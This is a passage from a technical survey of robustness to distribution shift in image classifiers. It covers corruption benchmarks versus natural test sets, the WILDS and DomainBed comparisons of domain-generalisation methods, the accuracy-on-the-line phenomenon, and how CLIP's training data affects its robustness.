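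To see whether this was typical, Taori and colleagues left out the standard models and calculated the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on each natural set. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation.

| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
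| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 |

Corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for only about 6% of the variation. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. On ImageNet-A, neither kind of synthetic robustness correlated with effective robustness when separate lines were fitted on either side of the bend.

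However, a weakness of the ImageNetV2 figure is that effective robustness hardly varies on that set, with published values from about −1.4 to +2.1 points. With 10,000 photographs, sampling error alone makes an accuracy of around 65% uncertain by about 0.9 points in either direction, and four ResNet-50s trained without any robustness method ranged from −0.77 to +0.31 points in effective robustness. Noise must make up a good part of the differences, and it pulls any correlation towards zero. The result is therefore good evidence that no method achieved much on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. I find the ObjectNet result more informative because its photographs differ visibly from ImageNet's.

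The correlations for video are also too high to dismiss. Taori and colleagues call them significant though "not very strong", and leave the reason open.

### Single corruptions as predictors

An average over 38 settings could obscure a few corruptions that predict natural robustness. Correlations were relatively high for brightness (0.56 for ImageNetV2 and 0.48 for ObjectNet) and colour saturation (0.55 and 0.43), but close to zero on both sets for all four noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle).

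These figures come from ImageNet-C's saved files. Taori and colleagues also generated the corruptions afresh, without saving the images, because earlier work had found that JPEG compression of the saved files can affect accuracy considerably. In this version, the correlations for brightness fell to 0.34 and 0.11. Brightness lost most of its value as a predictor, which makes it hard to rely on.

Robustness to a corruption may predict how well models handle new photographs even when training on that corruption doesn't help. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened pictures had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, practically the same as the −0.36 of the ordinary network trained alongside it. Models that cope with changes in brightness may tend to share some other quality that helps with new photographs, which the ResNet-50 didn't gain from this training.

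Gu and colleagues had earlier reported a much closer link, with correlations near 0.95 between performance on video and accuracy under changes of brightness, hue and saturation. Taori and colleagues found corresponding correlations of 0.1 to 0.5. They attributed the difference to their own stricter human checks of the video frames and to Gu and colleagues not fully controlling for ordinary accuracy. An accurate model does well on both colour changes and video frames, so the two scores rise together even if neither skill contributes to the other.

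For example, a network trained with altered saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the colours changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, the first network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

### More data, with uneven results

Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, but the benefit on ImageNetV2 was small. The most accurate model in the collection, an EfficientNet-L2 also trained on 300 million Google images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. It lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to lose 8.6.

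The ResNet-101 in the table also trained on a similar amount of data, 300 million Google pictures, but ended up slightly below the trend. Effective robustness was as low as −1.35 points among the BiT networks, which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of almost 22,000 classes. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the largest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, 2.1 points, although its dataset was much smaller than Google's or Instagram's.

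Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data quantity by shrinking the standard training set. They trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to one thirty-second of the pictures, and separately on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not, so the networks only moved along the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

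This doesn't rule out an effect of quantity at larger scales. The smaller versions of ImageNet had the same sources and photographic habits as the full dataset, so the experiment varied the amount of data but not its diversity. Taori and colleagues also suggest that extra data may begin to help only once accuracy on the original test is near its maximum, and their networks were all well short of that.

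*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found a larger benefit from pretraining, but the benefit was again smaller on real data. It compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ones that started from ImageNet-trained weights. Pretraining raised the average score from 62.4 to 81.5 on datasets with deliberately controlled shifts, and from 53.9 to 61.6 on real-world ones.

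### Art, blur, shopfronts and clothes

*The Many Faces of Robustness* examines the same question using four new kinds of data. The first, ImageNet-R (R for renditions), has 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions. The second has photographs that were blurred when they were taken. The third has photographs of shopfronts that vary by camera, year and country. The fourth has photographs of clothing that vary in factors such as camera viewpoint and zoom.

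The paper reports that larger models and artificial data augmentation can improve results on real shifts, contrary to claims in earlier work. The methods helped when the shift affected texture or local image statistics (the patterns among neighbouring pixels), as renditions and blur do. They did not help with shopfronts from a new country, and none of them helped consistently across everything tested.

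Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own collection. Controlling for ordinary accuracy did not remove the gain on ImageNet-R. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNeXt-101 had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and a ResNet-50 had 10.2. They found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

The two groups therefore agree on more than their headline claims suggest. Both find that the best augmentation methods help with renditions, and each also finds natural shifts on which those methods do nothing. They disagree about which test sets should represent "natural shift" in general. Corruption benchmarks seem to be poor guides to natural shift if researchers start with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but quite good ones if they start with ImageNet-R and real blur.

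The result also depends on which models are included. Across all the models with a robustness method or extra data, the correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35. When Taori and colleagues excluded models that used adversarial training or extra data, it rose to 0.76. ImageNet-C was therefore a fairly good guide to performance on ImageNet-R for someone comparing augmentation methods. The correlation across all the models is lower because adversarial training and extra data affect the two tests differently.

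Models trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, well above DeepAugment's. The comparison is hard to interpret because people post drawings and paintings on Instagram, so a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures may already have seen many renditions. If so, ImageNet-R is less of a shift for it than for a network trained only on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues asked the makers of the Instagram models how common renditions were in the training data, but had no answer by the time they published.

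### Does resemblance decide what carries over?

Gains may carry over when the real shift resembles the alterations used in training, which would reconcile these findings. Real blur looks like synthetic blur, and some of AugMix's training pictures look motion-blurred. Paintings replace an object's usual texture, and DeepAugment also distorts texture. But noise and warping do not imitate anything in a second collection of ordinary photographs, or in a picture of a foreign shopfront with unfamiliar signs and goods.

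The idea extends a result from Mintun and colleagues, who found that the similarity between training alterations and synthetic test corruptions predicted the error. They did not measure natural shifts, and say they don't address them directly.

The YouTube frames provide some support. On the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one, with an effective robustness of 5.4. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and training on a mixture of noise, contrast changes, motion blur and compression raised it by 5.0. Online video is usually compressed and often a little blurred, so these are roughly the methods that should help if resemblance to the test images matters. Taori and colleagues reported these gains without explaining them, and the same methods didn't help consistently on the other natural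 sets.

Resemblance between the training alterations and the test pictures doesn't explain some of the results well. Training on greyscale pictures gave the highest effective robustness of the listed augmentations on YTBB-Robust, 6.9 points, even though YouTube videos are mostly in colour. It improved accuracy by only 1.8 points. Adversarial training is harder to explain. It makes small changes to pixel values that look nothing like a painting, yet a network trained this way, with added layers to remove noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, and its accuracy there rose by 5.7 points. Perhaps adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture, which would help with paintings whatever the training pictures looked like. If so, resemblance is only one reason why gains carry over.

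Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) ran a partial test in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asking which collections of synthetic corruptions best predict robustness on natural test sets. They calculated the overlapping score for every pair among 40 corruptions, then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five categories correspond to recognisable kinds of change (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

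A separate check on 21 models supported the categories. Fifteen had some robustness method or special training, and the other six were ordinary counterparts. The average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones. A model that is robust to one kind of blur is usually robust to another, but its robustness to blur is a very poor guide to its robustness to colour changes.

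Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of random benchmarks, 1,000 for each combination of size and number of categories. They calculated how closely the 21 models' robustness on each benchmark matched their robustness on five natural sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories covered | Average correlation with the natural sets |
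|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories improved the prediction even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Spreading the corruptions evenly across categories also helped. With 12 corruptions spread evenly over the six categories, the average correlation was 0.740, and replacing some of them so that a few categories dominated lowered it to 0.680. ImageNet-C is unbalanced in this sense, since eight of its 15 corruptions overlap. Neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-P had an average correlation above about 0.70.

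The broad benchmarks had their largest advantage on unusual pictures. Their correlation with ImageNet-R was 0.71, while neither of the 2019 benchmarks exceeded 0.57. Laugros and colleagues don't know why the order reversed on ImageNetV2, where the correlation was 0.79 for the broad benchmarks and at least 0.86 for both of the 2019 benchmarks.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for ImageNetV2, and the measure of robustness probably explains much of the difference. Laugros and colleagues used the plain fall in accuracy from ordinary to shifted pictures. They acknowledge that this measure is fair only for comparing models with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, and write that their models meet this condition. But their models range from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures, and Taori and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracies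 of 69.8% and 84.2% for networks of those two types. More accurate models tend to lose less on both kinds of test, which would raise the correlations even if corruption robustness itself contributed nothing.

This objection applies less to the comparison between narrow and broad benchmarks, because the same 21 models are used for both. The comparison fits the idea that resemblance matters, since a broad set of corruptions is more likely to include something like the change in new photographs. But the improvement is modest, and the experiment doesn't measure how closely the training alterations resemble natural shifts.

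Measuring that would take a new method, because the distance that Mintun and colleagues use compares pictures before and after an alteration, and a sculpture of a toucan has no unaltered original. Researchers would also have to rank the natural shifts by resemblance before looking at the models' scores. It is easy to say afterwards that DeepAugment's distortions look like paintings, but it would have been much harder to predict from the pictures alone that greyscale training would do so well on YouTube videos.

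## WILDS and DomainBed, tests on new hospitals, cameras and styles

The natural test sets in the comparison by Taori and colleagues contain everyday objects from classes that ImageNet models were trained on. A hospital or conservation group usually faces a narrower problem. It trains a model on data from the places it has access to, then uses the model elsewhere. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets for studying this problem, assembled with the help of specialists in each field. They include tissue slides, wildlife photographs, satellite images, molecules and online comments.

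Every example in WILDS belongs to a domain, a group with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera. In some datasets, the test domains are missing from the training data, a problem known as domain generalisation. In others, the same domains appear in training and testing but in different proportions, and the model should do well on each one. Several datasets combine the two problems.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its distribution shift made ordinary models much worse, so WILDS scores don't measure how often real shifts do harm. They also tested driving scenes from different locations and several kinds of change in product reviews, but left these shifts out because performance barely dropped.

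### Tumours at a fifth hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS consists of about 450,000 squares cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Each square is 96 pixels wide, and the model has to decide whether its central region contains tumour tissue. Half of the squares contain some there. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides, and earlier research suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation.

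Koh and colleagues trained a network on 30 slides from three hospitals. They used ten slides from a fourth hospital to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, and tested the network on ten slides from a fifth. They repeated the training ten times with the same settings but different random seeds.

| Source of the squares | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
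| The three training hospitals | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| The fifth hospital | 70.3 | 6.4 |

Moving to a typical new hospital probably lowers accuracy by less than the 23-point gap between the first and last rows. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its squares looked the most distinctive. The 93.2% may also be inflated, because it was measured on new squares from the same 30 slides the network had trained on.

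To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to read, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with the hospital. Accuracy still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. But a hospital that can label even one of its own slides may gain more from that than from any of the specialised training methods Koh and colleagues tried, none of which raised accuracy above 70.3%.

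### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a burst of pictures when heat or movement sets them off. iWildCam2020-WILDS has 203,029 of these pictures from 323 cameras in several countries. The model gives each picture one of 182 labels, all of them animal species except "empty". Koh and colleagues trained on pictures from 243 cameras and tested on pictures from 48 others. For comparison, they also tested on pictures that the training cameras took on different days.

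Accuracy fell only from 75.7% at the familiar cameras to 71.6% at the new ones. But about a third of the photographs are empty, and a few common species dominate the rest, so a model can be fairly accurate without recognising rare animals. Those are often the ones that ecologists most need to count. The main score is therefore macro F1. For each species,

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the model's labels for that species that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of that species' pictures that the model finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common antelope. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures are empty and 10 show an ocelot. A program that always answers "empty" has an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only 47, because its F1 for ocelots is zero.

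Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at the familiar cameras to 31.0 at the new ones. Each camera has its own background, angle and lighting, and certain animals pass it regularly. Koh and colleagues suspect that the model learns to expect particular species in particular places. If a training camera often photographs ocelots beside a fallen tree, the tree helps to predict the label there but is useless or misleading elsewhere. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not reliably in other data.

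The size of the loss depends on which cameras are in the test. At 32 other new cameras, which Koh and colleagues set aside for choosing settings, the same models had lower accuracy (62.7%) but higher macro F1 (37.4) than at the 48 test cameras. The two groups differ in their share of empty pictures and in which rare species appear. Koh and colleagues expect the gap to remain in a stricter comparison on the same test pictures, but did not run one for this dataset.

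### Averages and worst groups

For new hospitals and cameras, the score is an average over all the test pictures or species. An average would be a poor measure for a model meant to serve several known groups equally well. In FMoW-WILDS, for example, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. The dataset has far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas, and one model labelled 55.3% of the images of the Americas correctly but only 32.8% of those of Africa. An average over all images would mostly reflect the regions with the most images, so Koh and colleagues report accuracy for the region where the model does worst.

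In Koh and colleagues' test of online comments, a model was 92.2% accurate on average at judging whether comments were toxic, but only 56.0% accurate on its worst group. The groups were the toxic and the harmless comments that mentioned each of eight demographic identities. Training with Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Group DRO can help here because the training data include every group, if only in small numbers, but it can't give more weight to a test hospital that is missing from the training set.

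A model can score poorly on one group for reasons other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues also used records of street stops by the New York police to train models to predict whether a person carried a weapon. Performance differed widely between racial groups and locations, and the differences remained even when they trained models specifically on the groups with the worst results. They concluded that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and left the dataset out of WILDS.

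### Choosing a model is part of the method

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training networks to handle unseen domains, but had tested them under different conditions. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions using DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets. In one dataset, PACS, the domains are styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A network is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and the process is repeated until each style has been used for testing.

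One of the nine methods was ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the pictures from all the training domains and minimises the average loss. The other eight use the domain labels. CORAL, for instance, penalises a network if the means and covariances of its features differ between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Both are based on the assumption that whatever stays constant across the training domains will also hold in a new one.

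All of these methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Engineers normally choose them by checking accuracy on held-back data from the same distribution as the test data. No such data exists for an unseen domain, so any way of choosing the settings has to assume something about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

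In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing among trained models. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domains, averaged over the seven datasets.

| How the model was chosen | Ordinary training (%) | Best specialised method (%) |
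|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Average accuracy when each training domain is left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Accuracy on labelled pictures from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any rule. MMD, which also makes features similar across domains, came closest. Ordinary training beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and add that other methods might improve with the same changes. The result therefore does not refute the earlier papers, but it shows that many of them had used a weak baseline.

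Koh and colleagues found much the same with three specialised methods on WILDS. At the fifth hospital, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%, all below ordinary training. At the new cameras, CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points of macro F1, but IRM scored less than half as high as ordinary training.

### What test labels add to a score

The third rule in the table is not a fair way to report results, because it uses labels that nobody would have for a new domain. Its effect is clearest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, where colour predicts the class in two of the domains and the relation reverses in the third.

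| Accuracy on Colored MNIST (%) | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Chosen with test-domain labels | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM appears to beat the baseline by 18 points if only IRM is tuned on test labels. The gain is about 12 points if both methods are tuned that way, and there is no gain if neither is.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on one part of the test domain and measured accuracy on another, so luck with particular pictures can't explain the jump. The labels show which settings produce a network that does not depend on colour. A check on the training domains tends to reject such a network, because colour helps there. Anyone who had labelled pictures from the new domain could also train on them.

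Networks can average 52%, about what guessing would give, without guessing in every domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods have high accuracy in the two domains where the colour rule agrees and poor accuracy in the reversed one. Colored MNIST also has a large effect on the overall averages. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out each training domain in turn, ordinary training's score on this dataset fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Its average over the seven datasets fell by 3.2 points, about 2.5 of which came from Colored MNIST.

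It is still uncertain how best to choose a model without using the test domain. In DomainBed, choosing by accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains generally worked better than leaving out a whole domain for validation. On WILDS, a separate validation domain gave similar or better results. At Camelyon17's fifth hospital, networks scored 70.3% when Koh and colleagues chose settings on the fourth hospital and 65.8% when they chose them on the training hospitals. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it may partly be chance. Koh and colleagues suggest that the rules perform differently because WILDS tends to have more domains, while those in DomainBed can be as different as cartoons and photographs. But the number of domains can't be the whole explanation, since Camelyon17 has only five hospitals.

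Another option is to estimate accuracy from unlabelled pictures of the new domain. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare a classifier's predictions with a blend of those predictions and the predictions of CLIP, a model with much broader training. Their error-rate estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. That might be accurate enough to detect a collapse at a new hospital, but it is probably too coarse to choose between methods that differ by less than a point, unless the estimates for all of them are wrong in the same direction.

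The test domain is also supposed to be unseen, but a network that starts from pretrained weights has already learned from pictures outside the listed training domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address this. The problem is greater with web-scale models. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that these models' training data may already cover many of the benchmarks.

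### Does ordinary training still keep up in 2026?

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose settings using only the training domains. As with DomainBed, they concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training and that none is consistently the best.

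Their own tables show better results for the specialised methods. The figures below are average accuracies on unseen domains for networks trained on more than one domain.

| Task | Ordinary training (%) | MOOSA (%) | Best specialised method (%) | Trained on the test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video, sound and motion | 63.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, same inputs | 67.9 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
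| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Dong and colleagues report ten such averages, counting the action tasks with fewer inputs, and MOOSA beat ordinary training in every one, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat ordinary training in all ten. "Marginal" fairly describes the sentiment results but not the motor-fault results.

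Rankings do change from task to task. MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions from video and motion, but came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. So the 2020 finding holds only in part. No specialised method is a safe choice for every problem, but some give consistent gains on these tasks. It is unclear whether this also applies to models that only classify images, because several of the new methods work by balancing or translating between kinds of input.

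### Accuracy on the line

When ordinary training does as well as any other method, the simplest way to prepare a model for a new domain may be to improve its accuracy on the old one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how often this works. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy outside it. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, which is similar to the logit.

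On many shifts, the points fell close to a rising straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
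| iWildCam-WILDS, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data from the same source changed models' accuracy on the original and shifted data together, so the models stayed on the same line. They usually lost accuracy on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Most therefore had close to zero effective robustness, which is the distance above such a line.

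If clean accuracy almost determines accuracy in synthetic fog, a better fog score from one of these models mostly shows that it is a better classifier. The Gaussian noise score adds more information, because clean accuracy predicts it poorly. Miller and colleagues found that, for every corruption, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they could not explain why.

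They offer a simple model of how the lines arise. Suppose there are two classes, whose examples cluster around the points μ and −μ with spread σ in every direction. The shift moves μ to α·μ + β·Δ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γ·σ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the two accuracies then obey

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_old) + (β/(γ·σ))·(θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is usually tiny, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular θ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scores 90% on the old data would score about 82% on the new, and one that scores 95% would score about 88%.

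The same model suggests that the line should break if Δ is related to what the classifiers have learned, because the second term no longer vanishes. The line can also break when the shift changes how features vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, but standard Gaussian noise alters each pixel independently. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

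Camelyon17 is the most worrying exception. Networks that were about 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging each design over ten runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. One possible cause is that many image patches from the same slide are nearly alike, so the test contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, results outside the training distribution became more variable.

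### When a background cue reverses

Sometimes better accuracy inside the training distribution goes with worse accuracy outside it. Imagine a classifier that has to tell impalas from ocelots. The animal's shape alone gives the right answer in 80% of pictures. At the training cameras, 90% of the animals stand in front of their usual background, grass for impalas and forest for ocelots. At the new cameras only 10% do. Suppose a model judges a share w of the pictures by background and the rest by shape. Its accuracy in per cent is

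80·(1 − w) + 90·w = 80 + 10·w at the training cameras

80·(1 − w) + 10·w = 80 − 70·w at the new ones

For every point a model gains at the training cameras by using the background, it loses seven at the new ones. The last column shows what would happen if the cue only weakened and the background still matched 85% of the time.

| Share judged by background | Training cameras (%) | New cameras, cue reversed (%) | New cameras, cue weakened (%) |
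|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Half | 85 | 45 | 82.5 |
| All | 90 | 10 | 85 |

An engineer who chose the model with the best accuracy at the training cameras would pick the one that is wrong nine times out of ten after the reversal. If the cue were only weakened, the same choice would be correct, because the background would still be a better guide than shape and the models that rely on it most would score highest.

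Salaudeen and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, that a benchmark may be unable to test whether models rely on misleading cues if accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rises together. Their argument would also help explain why methods designed to ignore such cues gain so little on many benchmarks.

But a rising line can have another cause. Suppose every model classifies 30% of the pictures by background, and the models differ only in how well they recognise shapes, with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. They would score 69%, 76% and 83% at the training cameras and 45%, 52% and 59% after the reversal. These scores lie on a perfect rising line, even though reversing the cue lowers every model's accuracy by 24 points. A model that ignored the background and recognised 80% of shapes would score 80% in both places, far above the line. The trend therefore depends on which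 models researchers include as well as on the benchmark, and they would need to add some designed to avoid the cue before concluding that the benchmark can't detect reliance on it.

Teney and colleagues later found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can be inversely related in real datasets, not just invented examples. The Camelyon17 results also suggest this. Choosing settings on the training hospitals instead of the fourth hospital raised accuracy at the training hospitals from 93.2% to 98.7%, but lowered it at the fifth hospital from 70.3% to 65.8%.

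The two accuracies can also move in opposite directions without a reversed cue. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough. iWildCam seems to have both. Some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same animal label, including frames taken after the animal has left, and the backgrounds contain many irrelevant details. Yet its pretrained models still follow a rising line, so wrong labels and nuisance features don't always produce an inverse relation.

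More data helps only if it contains the right contrast. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* added another training domain to Colored MNIST. When colour had its usual relationship to the label in the added domain, accuracy in the reversed test domain stayed far below the median, but when that relationship was reversed in the added domain, the worst result came much closer to the median.

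## LAION-C and models that have already seen the corruptions

Web-scale training sets contain hundreds of millions of pictures, including paintings, blurred snapshots and heavily compressed files. A model trained on them may do well on a robustness test because it has learned to generalise, or because its training already included the test conditions. LAION-C, a benchmark published in 2025, is designed to separate these explanations by using artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. The experiments that led to it mostly concern CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text.

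### How CLIP learned from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, and the two embeddings have the same length, so a program can calculate how similar a picture and a text are. Training takes a batch of N pairs at a time. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For picture i, the loss is

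−ln( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) )

where s(i,j) is the similarity between picture i and text j, the sum runs over all N texts in the batch, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when a picture is much closer to its own text than to any other. A second term does the same for each text. The batches contained 32,768 pairs, so the network had to match each picture to one text out of 32,768.

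CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and choosing the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training pictures for the task. An engineer could add auto-rickshaws to a list of vehicles by typing the word, but CLIP would recognise them only if it had learned what the word means. It can still choose only from the classes on the list.

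Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these sets by up to 75%.

They then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the natural sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which was built in much the same way as ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The classifier had apparently learned a good deal from the labels that was specific to ImageNet.

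Some of CLIP's measured advantage comes from its flexible class names and has little to do with vision. The test sets made from YouTube videos include the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model is marked correct for answering "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person" itself. Giving it each test set's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets.

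Radford and colleagues also looked for test pictures in the training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. But a duplicate search finds only copies of the test pictures, so it can't be used to tell whether the training data contain thousands of other sketches or blurred photographs.

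CLIP's training data included almost no images like those in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, and CLIP labelled only 88% of the digits correctly. Logistic regression, a simple method, does better when trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and instead relies on training data so varied that most inputs will be familiar. Their conclusion is plausible, but 88% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so some of what CLIP had learned did transfer to the digits.

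### Which part of CLIP's training made the difference?

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for this kind of advantage: the training set's size, its distribution, language in training, language to describe the classes, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size because Taori and colleagues had already shrunk the training set without changing effective robustness.

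To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 on the pictures with these captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, so the captions added no effective robustness. Initialising the caption-trained model with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised its accuracy but didn't move it off the line.

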